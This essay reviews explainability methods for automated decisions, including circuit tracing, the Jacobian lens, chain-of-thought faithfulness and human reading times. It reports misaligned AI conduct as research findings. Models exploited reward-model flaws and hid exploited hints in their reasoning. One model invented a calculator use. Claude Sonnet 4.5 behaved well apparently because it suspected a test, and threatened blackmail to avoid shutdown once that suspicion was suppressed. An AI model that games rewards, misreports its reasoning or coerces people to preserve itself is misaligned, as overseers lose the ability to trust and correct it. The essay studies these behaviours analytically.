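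The tools do almost nothing to answer the complaint that nobody can justify the decision, as the braking example shows. If the engineers had set the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.8, the car would have driven on. The threshold was as necessary to the braking as motion, shape or lane position, but it isn't an input, so a tool that varies only the inputs can't show its effect.

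## Explaining a decision from the model's internals or its stated reasoning

Running the car's software on altered inputs shows that motion and shape together raise the braking score much more than either does alone, but it doesn't show why. The network may have learned to recognise pedestrians and misclassified the sheet of plastic as one, or it may brake for any large thing that moves. Both mechanisms could produce the same eight scores, but each would need a different fix. The engineer can look for the answer in the network's internal activity or, if the system includes a language model, in the reasons that model writes for its decisions. Researchers have developed both approaches mainly on language models, which also drive many of today's software agents.

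### Splitting internal activity into features

While a neural network runs, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. An engineer can look at all of them and learn almost nothing, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

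A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the spreading. It is a small second network that engineers train to rewrite the activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In a simple version,

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a,\qquad \text{minimise}\ \ \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, which researchers call features, and $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. The first part of the quantity to minimise penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises having many features active at once. People label the features only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most.

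Suppose the car's network had only two neurons, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8 when the car detected the plastic. The dictionary has entries for "moving" (1, 0), "person-shaped" (0, 1) and "wind-blown sheet" (0.6, 0.8). The engineer could describe the state as 0.6 of "moving" plus 0.8 of "person-shaped", or as 1.0 of "wind-blown sheet". Both descriptions copy the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the second because its feature activations add up to 1.0 instead of 1.4. If training had never produced a "wind-blown sheet" entry, she would get the first description, and she couldn't tell from the copy that an entry was missing, because the copy would still be perfect.

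The labels can be wrong too. Ameisen's team at first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct this because it is easy to run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of the objects a car might encounter.

### Tracing one output through the features

To explain a decision from a list of active features, someone has to work out how the features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, do this with an attribution graph.

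1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the network that process information at each word. Its features take the place of the neurons there, and the result is a "replacement model".
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they add whatever corrections are needed to make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information the network carries over from earlier words.
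3. The input to each feature is now a plain sum. A feature $s$ contributes $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$ to a later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Drawing all these contributions as arrows gives a graph that runs from the prompt to the output.
4. They remove the arrows and features that matter least, and group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

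In the braking example, a feature labelled "pedestrian" might receive 0.5 from "moving" and 0.5 from "person-shaped", and switch on only when the total exceeds 0.8. It therefore raises the braking score only when both are present. A graph of the braking would show two arrows meeting at "pedestrian", and the engineer would learn that the car had classified plastic as a person. She could not have learned this from SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which assign credit only to the model's inputs.

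In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also ran straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model actually uses the intermediate step, because they made the swap in the original model and the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

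### How often it works and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. This limits the method's use in crash investigations, because an investigator has to explain a particular crash and can't switch to an easier case as a researcher can.

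When the method works, a trained person can reportedly often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it can take longer. In a summary of the research, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. This is partly because the graphs are large. The standard trimming removes about nine-tenths of a graph's features while losing only a fifth of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows can remain.

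Some of this reading may become automatic. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes software that groups features by how they respond to specially varied prompts. On a score that rewards only complete explanations, its simplified graphs averaged 0.53 out of 1. It was tested on only two familiar examples, both about capital cities, so it's hard to know how it would do on an unfamiliar failure. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free tools that outsiders can use on popular models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

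The accuracy figures are mixed. Ameisen's team tested their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model without the corrections from step 2. It chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy ones where the original was at least 80% confident. With the corrections, the outputs agree by construction, but the two models may still reach them differently, so the team made matching changes inside both and compared the effects. These were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer.

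The graphs also can't explain why the network drew on one earlier word instead of another, because they take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three years the Second World War ended in, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

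By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when a decision depended on a feature staying off. This gap matters more for accidents. If the car had failed to brake for a pedestrian standing still, the explanation might be that the "pedestrian" feature never switched on, which the graph would not show. The engineer could add the feature by hand if she already suspected it.

An attribution graph explains a single output, which fits premise B1 of the rejoinder, that explanation tools work one decision at a time. Some results apply to many outputs. Lindsey's team studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, and in only one of 100 when they removed the dialogue formatting. Suppressing it and related features cut the chance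 that the model would make one of its odd additions, a verse about the poem it had just written, from about 48% to 12%. An engineer who found something like this before release would have learned about a whole class of future answers.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the connections between features independently of any prompt, which would be a global explanation. They succeeded for small-number addition, but elsewhere most connections were hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still be strongly connected.

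### Turning activations into words

Later methods try to skip most of the labelling and graph-reading by translating activations directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to find the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the internal state at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$. The lens averages the effect of a small change there on the final layer, over positions and a thousand prompts:

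$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's table for converting its final state into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce in response to a state from how it uses that state in one text. The team uses the name "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that the lens can read.

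Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes swaps like the one with Texas. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows "spider" partway through. When the researchers replace the "spider" pattern with "ant", the answer becomes 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

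The limitations are just as relevant to a car. Gurnee and colleagues note that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit, and that its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers deleted its most active contents, the model lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning but still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

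In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An engineer who relied on the lens or on Claude's own answer to explain the writing would have been wrong about what was controlling it. Braking for an obstacle may be more like continuing a passage than naming a language, since a driving network does it constantly, but this is a guess because a driving network may be organised differently.

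*J-Space*, an outside write-up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so the basic technique doesn't depend on access to Claude.

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in full sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) explains that an activation oracle receives a prompt in which another model's activations replace some of the words, along with a question about them in ordinary English. This is convenient because the oracle can answer whatever the engineer asks. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that its answer is plain text "with no sign of certainty". One remedy the paper describes is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough.

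A natural language autoencoder works without questions. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the training objective as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

where AV is the model that writes the description and AR is the one that rebuilds the activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt version recovered about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the original, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

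The objective compares two lists of numbers without checking whether the sentence between them is true, so a good score doesn't show that the sentence is faithful. If the first model wrote "a pedestrian is crossing" every time the car detected loose plastic, the second could learn to turn that sentence back into the activations for plastic, and the false description would get an excellent score. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model was processing, which people can check, and that further training doesn't lower the rate of false claims. A description can still suggest a hypothesis, which the engineer then has to test by changing the activations or the input.

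### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It takes less work to obtain than an attribution graph, and anyone can read it. It can also influence the answer, because the model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so it is a better candidate for a faithful explanation than a reason the model gives afterwards.

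The explanation a model gives after answering can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. It described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating that the sum was near 92 and another working out that it ended in 5, which combined to give 95. The researchers suggest this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through a separate process that nobody wrote down.

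Does a chain of thought do better? The same team examined three. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did get its answer from the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the last, the prompt added that a person had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model knew from the problem that its cosine would next be multiplied by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.76.)

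When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning about the cosine changed to reach the new one, while its reasoning about the square root reached the correct answer every time. These examples show that a chain of thought can look like a calculation even when the model worked backwards from the answer. They can't show how common unfaithful reasoning is, because there are only three, all picked by hand, and the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for.

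In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' stated reasoning mentions a known influence on their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised Claude's rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

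In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting an incorrect hint. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These figures measure omission on a task where omission is easy. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, whereas it may be unable to carry out a long, complicated plan without writing some of it down. So a chain of thought may be a better guide to how an agent booked a complex trip than to why it preferred one answer out of four. But an important cause can be as simple as a hint. If an agent chose a supplier because of a line hidden in a web page and didn't mention it, its chain of thought would leave out what an investigator needed to know.

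Results from 2026 give further reasons for caution. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did, but before it had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its apparent suspicion that the scenario was a test was therefore part of why it behaved well, and any explanation that left this out, however sensible, would have been incomplete. A model's writing can also leave out its uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who report that a model's activations contain a signal of uncertainty that does not show up in the confidence it expresses in writing.

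Models may also differ in how fully their chain of thought reports what drives their answers, as the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 suggest. So a company can't measure this in one model and assume the figure holds for another.

### Driving models that give reasons with their actions

Some developers have built driving systems on language models so that the car can produce a sentence along with its steering. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) present one called XYZ-Drive in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*. It passes a camera image, a map of the area around the car and the next point on the route through a shared network. One output sets the steering and speed, and another starts a short written explanation. Patapati and colleagues argue that producing both in the same pass "eliminates potential mismatches" between what the car does and the reason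 it gives.

If $h$ is the state of the shared network, the action is $f(h)$ and the stated reason is $g(h)$, so neither depends on the other. An engineer could delete $g$, or replace it with a function that always outputs "the light is red", and the car would brake just as before.

A stated reason can be faithful without causing the action, just as a fuel gauge can be accurate without powering the engine. But something has to make $g$ describe the parts of $h$ that $f$ uses. The training objective printed in the paper has terms for matching an expert's steering and speed, for smoothness and for avoiding collisions, but none for the text. Training the text on human-written explanations wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the system would learn what a person would say about such a scene. Claude learned to describe carrying the 1 when explaining its addition in the same way.

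The experiments don't fill the gap. Patapati and colleagues removed or weakened many parts of the system to see how performance changed, but they never did this to the stated reason. They also excluded the part of the benchmark that includes human explanations, because it lacked other data they needed. They report that the car completed 95% of its test routes, against 80% for the previous best system, although elsewhere in the paper they give the improvement as 4 points instead of 15. These figures measure driving performance, not the quality of the explanations. A separate safety monitor can also override the model when a collision seems imminent. When it does, the stated reason explains a command that the car didn't follow.

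The engineer could test such reasons with the methods already described. If the stated reason is that the object was moving, she can rerun the scene with the sheet lying still. She can also suppress the internal pattern for motion and check that both the braking and the stated reason change. If a system wrote its reason first and then computed the action from it, she could test the reason more directly by editing it and seeing whether the car responds. But that design makes the car wait for the reason before it acts. Patapati and colleagues describe their system as real-time and put the reaction time it needs at roughly 100 milliseconds, yet they publish no measured delay for either output.

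### Which systems become less opaque

Internal methods make a model's mechanism less of a black box, and unlike input-based tools they can reveal intermediate steps such as "Texas". So far they work only for some outputs of some language models, and only for people who have the model's weights. An outside investigator can trace an open model independently but needs the developer's cooperation to trace a closed one. These methods are therefore much better suited to a software agent built on a language model than to the network that brakes a car, for which the evidence reviewed here includes no comparable tracing.

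These tools help less with prediction. A feature that is active in every dialogue is a useful warning about future behaviour, but such findings are still rare. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a search that finds no problem is only modest evidence that there is none.

Stated reasoning is the only one of these explanations that comes as a justification. "I braked because someone was crossing" would, if true, be a good reason to brake hard. The rear driver may accept it more readily than a heatmap or a graph, even though a system can produce that sentence whether or not a "pedestrian" feature contributed to the braking.

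## Whether an explanation can be used before a fast decision takes effect

A driving system that writes its reason in the same pass as its steering command seems to avoid the problem of late explanations, since nobody has to wait for a separate analysis. But a passenger who wants to prevent a mistake still has to read the reason, decide whether it is a good one, and act. Premise B4 of the rejoinder holds that nobody can use the explanation of a split-second decision before the action takes effect. For a given decision, this is true whenever

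$$t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{show}}+t_{\text{read}}+t_{\text{judge}}+t_{\text{act}}>t_{\text{window}}$$

where $t_{\text{window}}$ is the decision window and the other terms are the times needed to compute the explanation, show it, read it, judge it and act on it.

The definition of timing in *In Terms of Explainability* leaves out most of these steps. An explanation that appears a millisecond before the car brakes counts as coming before the event, although nobody could use it in time.

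### The time available at 50 km/h

Braking for the sheet of plastic was unnecessary, but in a similar case a passenger with a brake pedal could save a life by stepping in. The object 25 m ahead is now a pedestrian, the software misclassifies her as a sheet of plastic, and the car is going to drive on.

A car travelling at speed $v$ with a deceleration of $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 50 km/h and 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, this is about 13.8 m. The passenger therefore has to brake within the first 11.2 m. If $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian, the window is

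$$t_{\text{window}}=\frac{d}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}\approx 1.8-1.0=0.8\ \text{seconds}$$

People read roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so the passenger could read about three words. Reading "Plastic sheet ahead" would take all the available time, leaving none for the system to compute the explanation or for her to doubt it or reach for the pedal. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that she was already looking at the display and that the brakes reach full force at once. If she was looking at the road, she could see the pedestrian and wouldn't need the explanation.

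Driving more slowly leaves her much more time. At 30 km/h the same formula gives 2.4 seconds, enough to read nine or ten words if she did nothing else.

### How quickly a computer can explain

Exact Shapley values, which give each input its average contribution over every order of arrival, require the model's output for every combination of inputs. With 20 inputs there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or 1,048,576. If each model run takes 10 milliseconds and the computer does them one after another, the explanation takes about 2.9 hours. (The braking example has only three inputs, so it needs eight runs and 80 milliseconds.)

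Engineers can avoid most of this work by drawing some orders at random and averaging over those. Each order of 20 inputs needs only 19 new runs, because the output with no inputs and the output with all 20 are the same for every order. A hundred orders therefore take about 1,900 runs, or 19 seconds.

Sampling introduces an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In the braking example, motion added between 0.10 and 0.50 to the score, depending on the order. An engineer who sampled 100 orders would usually get an average within about 0.03 of the true value, 0.30. With 25 orders, her average would usually be within about 0.06.

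Parallel hardware shortens the wait further, because the runs are independent. If a graphics processor can do 100 runs in the same 10 milliseconds, the sampled explanation takes about 0.2 seconds, while the exact one still takes 105 seconds. A plain gradient takes less computation than either, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. So some attributions fit into the passenger's 0.8 seconds, if the car's computer can spare the capacity while driving.

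Slower methods take far too long to explain a fast decision before it takes effect. Yaacov and colleagues' search for the obstacles that led to a simulated crash took at least 7 minutes per case, and a person tracing one output through a language model may need hours.

Premise B2 is that producing an explanation and reading it properly is laborious. The work of producing one depends on the tool and will shrink over time as hardware improves. Faster hardware doesn't reduce the work of reading it, which depends on people.

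### How long people take

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people spend on explanations when nobody is hurrying them. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they looked at a table of data, made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which data had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

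The analysis covered 283 people. In the team's statistical model, the baseline time for the final choice was about 4 seconds without an explanation. Highlighting multiplied this time by 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and text by 4.0, although all three presented the same information. A text explanation would bring the time to about 16 seconds, or 20 times the passenger's window. Those 16 seconds include reading, judging and clicking a button, but not computing the explanation.

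Participants who took their time weren't necessarily reading carefully. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to pick the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of them missed it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. It was also in the easiest task, where the AI's suggestion matched every participant's own first choice, so they had little reason to read on. But someone supervising a mostly reliable system is in a similar position, because the system usually does what she expects.

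In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason, either before or after the participant chose. The system picked the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the timed sessions, a clock counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, but participants could run over.

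In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed sessions. Those who saw the advice first took an average of 48 seconds per alien without the timer and 39 seconds with it. They followed wrong or second-best advice 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was also less clear because people who had worked with the timer kept working the same way after it was removed.

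The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who each worked either with timers throughout or without any. This time, people who saw the advice first were significantly more likely to follow poor advice under time pressure. They were also faster than people who had to choose before seeing the advice, and about as accurate overall.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes a supervisor will use explanations to catch a machine's mistakes. People in a hurry can save time by accepting the advice, so supervisors may scrutinize the explanation least when they are under the most pressure. However, Swaroop's team always showed the recommendation and the reason together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect came from the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a design that shows the two in stages, because it remains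 unclear whether adding an explanation improves decisions beyond the prediction alone.

Such measurements can easily leave out the time needed to show an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) displayed its explanations word by word and started timing each response only once all the text was on the screen. A passenger would also have to wait for the text to appear. The study found that the style of the explanation changed how often people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were.

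### Explaining before the vehicle acts

The car could announce its next action while there is still time to object. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes, with three unexpected events in each. On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, a voice explained each action 7 seconds in advance, with messages such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. On the last, the voice gave the reason and asked 7 seconds later for permission to act.

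Du and colleagues found that participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions in advance. They found no such benefit from explaining afterwards. Participants trusted the car less, and considered it less intelligent, when it asked for permission than when it only explained in advance. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

By the formula above, a car at 50 km/h would have to identify an obstacle 111 m away to give seven seconds' warning and still have room to stop. At 100 km/h, the distance is 250 m. A car may be able to identify a traffic jam or an approaching police car that far ahead, but not a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars.

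The experiment also couldn't show whether an early explanation helps people stop a mistake, because the car never made one, and the researchers had told participants that they wouldn't need to take over. Greater trust would not help a passenger who needed to brake.

In a 2015 study by Koo and others, which Du and colleagues review, people drove most safely when the car told them in advance both what it was doing and why, and least safely when it told them only what it was doing. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), giving both kinds of information also produced the greatest mental workload. The most useful explanation may therefore be the hardest for a driver to take in during an emergency.

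Taking back control adds another delay. A driver who has been looking at a phone usually needs seconds rather than tenths of a second to look up, work out what is happening and get her hands and feet into position. The car can save time by sounding the alarm first and explaining it later. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which the car explained its takeover requests only afterwards. Drivers felt they understood the system and its requests better, although they didn't trust it significantly more.

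Researchers have tried to work out when an explanation is worth giving. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) criticises earlier studies for overlooking differences between driving situations, and introduces a score from 0 to 1 for how much people need an explanation at each moment. *When2Talk* (2026) lists perceived risk and driving difficulty among the factors that affect how people rate a car's explanations. A sudden hazard could get a high score for need but leave no time for an explanation.

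According to the participants' instructions in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), the study's simulation pauses for 4 to 5 seconds at each intersection while the software produces a suggestion with a short explanation. On a real street, a car that stopped for 5 seconds to give an explanation might cause a rear-end collision.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* says that passengers should be able to get an intelligible explanation of an undesired action as soon as it occurs. This is easier to provide than an explanation before the action, but a car could provide it every time without giving anyone a chance to prevent the action.

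### Wood's argument about weapons

Wood thinks explanations matter less to troops than to designers, and only some of his reasons concern speed. He assumes that armed forces act in good faith, that they design weapons to hold fire in doubtful cases, and that the weapons don't keep learning in the field.

He begins with weapons that have nobody in the loop. He writes that explanations have "zero value during deployments" of such weapons, since nobody is watching while they operate. He also rejects having soldiers review the explanations beforehand, because nobody can know in advance what the weapon will encounter, or from what angle and in what light. A list of everything that might influence its decisions would be too long to use, and a shorter list might leave out the combination that matters.

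A person in or on the loop can at least read the explanation, but Wood sees dangers in both short and fuller ones. A short explanation may leave out the very feature that the system has misidentified, so it gives the operator no reason to intervene. If the system has performed well in the past, she may also have come to treat its explanations as justifications, and so may accept a bad one. A fuller explanation could reveal the fault, but she may not have time to read it in combat. She might also need a computer scientist's training to understand it, and the extra information could overload her.

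Even if designers found the right length, Wood thinks good explanations could do harm by making the weapon look easy to use. Commanders might assume that someone trained on one system can switch to a similar one, or that any thoughtful person can supervise a weapon by reading its explanations critically. They might also treat explainability as a formality before deployment. But explanations short enough for combat will omit subtle influences, and only someone who knows the particular system well can tell when an explanation is suspect.

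Wood proposes training people as "handlers" of particular systems, much as soldiers work with assault dogs. He illustrates this with his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. When Buddy knows food is nearby, he sniffs faster and more frantically, but a stranger told this would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" An animal psychologist might explain Buddy's motives better than Wood can and still be worse at predicting what the dog will do next.

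The point about weapons with nobody in the loop is correct, but it follows from the definition and would hold even if the explanations were perfect. Wood's rejection of advance review is a stronger claim and less well supported. He also says that extensive testing makes opaque systems behave predictably across many situations. If people can learn that much from watching a weapon in tests, it isn't obvious why they couldn't also learn something useful from its explanations of the same tests.

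His dilemma about length depends on how much time the person reading the explanation has. "Plastic sheet ahead" leaves out nearly everything the network did, but it is enough for a passenger who can see a pedestrian to know that the car is wrong. An operator with ten minutes to spare could read a short explanation first and ask for details if something looked odd. The dilemma is hard to avoid only when she has no time to look beyond the first explanation she is shown.

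Wood's warning about poorly trained operators is a prediction made without measurements, but Spillner's experiment lends it some support. When participants had chosen correctly and the AI contradicted them with a text explanation, those with no previous experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. The comparison was exploratory, and general experience with AI is not the same as knowing a particular weapon.

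### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Wood's example of a failure between people and machines is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 by the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with a computerised air-defence system called Aegis. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and all 290 people on board were killed. Wood cites a judgement that the crew trusted the system too much and had a poor interface. He argues that explainable AI would not have addressed the problem, because the problem was not the crew's ignorance of the processes inside Aegis. He thinks better communication between the units involved would have prevented the disaster.

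The crew had a few minutes to decide, which is long enough to read several paragraphs. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They had accurate information in time but misread it under stress. Frightened people with several things to attend to can therefore need more time than it takes to read an explanation.

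An explanation might still have helped. A display of the evidence for and against identifying the aircraft as a fighter, with its climb listed first, might have made someone hesitate, and such a list is close to an explanation of the identification. The case also differs from an autonomous engagement because the crew themselves decided to fire.

### Decisions that can wait

B4 follows only if the decision cannot be postponed. The rejoinder bases B4 on the fact that some decisions take a fraction of a second, but a decision can be fast without being urgent. A software agent can delete a folder in milliseconds, but it can usually ask first and wait until the next morning for an answer, while a car approaching a pedestrian has no time to ask.

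Target nomination, in which software suggests targets for people to consider, will often leave enough time to use an explanation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that an objection to one kind of military AI may not apply to another. They class target nomination as decision support, separate from autonomous weapons. One decision-support system they describe, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines data from satellites, radar and other sources. According to the company, users can ask it questions in plain English to clarify its outputs. An officer with an hour before a strike could ask for the reasons behind a suggestion, check them against other intelligence and ask again.

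Wood and colleagues warn that decision support has its own problems, such as people's tendency to trust the machine and to prefer action to inaction. Workload can also bring back the time pressure. An analyst who reviews 20 nominations in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each. With 1,000, she has 29 seconds, less than the 39 seconds that people under time pressure spent on an alien with a one-line explanation. This can happen even if none of the decisions is urgent, as long as her superiors expect her to get through the list.

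The time available for medical decisions varies widely. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, the radiologists who did better with heatmaps could look at an x-ray and the explanation together before they decided. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested computer advice in a more hurried setting, the treatment of badly injured children. They asked 35 clinicians to decide whether each patient in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A recorded voice described each case for 73 to 108 seconds, and the clinicians had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

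Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display gathered the important facts as the voice reported them. In the other six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no support. The gathered facts alone made no significant difference. But in 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. When correct advice appeared in time, clinicians then switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions. The researchers also found no sign that accuracy depended on whether the advice was right, which makes it hard to say how the advice helped. One doctor said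 that even wrong advice was useful because it made them stop and think.

Clinicians ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions in the experiment, so the time limit was rarely the reason the advice came too late. They started deciding while the voice was still talking, and in about half of the decisions they gave a first answer before they heard the examination findings. To influence someone, advice or an explanation has to arrive before she makes up her mind, which may be well before the deadline.

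Software agents that run for hours leave the most time to read explanations, but not enough to read all of them. An agent that takes a step every 10 seconds for three hours takes 1,080 steps. A supervisor who spends 16 seconds on the reason for each step would need 4.8 hours, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting for her. It would be more practical for her to read the plan before the agent starts and then approve only irreversible steps, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, which would add little delay. She would get the reasons in time, but they could still be unfaithful, like the answers of models that followed a hint without mentioning it.

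B4 is therefore true of fewer decisions than the rejoinder suggests. It holds for any system with nobody in the loop, whatever its speed, because nobody is there to read the explanation. It also holds for collision avoidance and other supervised actions where people have only a second or so to respond. Faster computers won't change that, although a program could check the system's decisions without reading an explanation. People can read an explanation if they have half a minute or a few minutes, but the experiments with aliens and injured children give little reason to expect that they will use it to catch errors. For a nominated target, a payment or a deletion that can wait, B4 is false unless somebody has set a pace that leaves no time to read.

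## Reconstructing a decision after an accident or complaint

The driver who ran into the car when it braked for the sheet of plastic can ask for an explanation, as can an insurer or a court, even though nobody could have read one in time to stop the braking. Answering them requires an audit, which is a review, after the event, of what a system did and why. Tools such as SHAP can help with an audit, but they need records to work on, and sometimes a good record makes the tools unnecessary.

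### The steps of an audit

An engineer who audits the braking would go through five steps.

1. She preserves the sensor recordings, the logs and the exact version of the software, including the 0.8 threshold, before anyone updates the car. Without the recordings she has nothing to replay, and without the original software she can only test a different system. Without the logs, she can't check whether a replay matches what happened.
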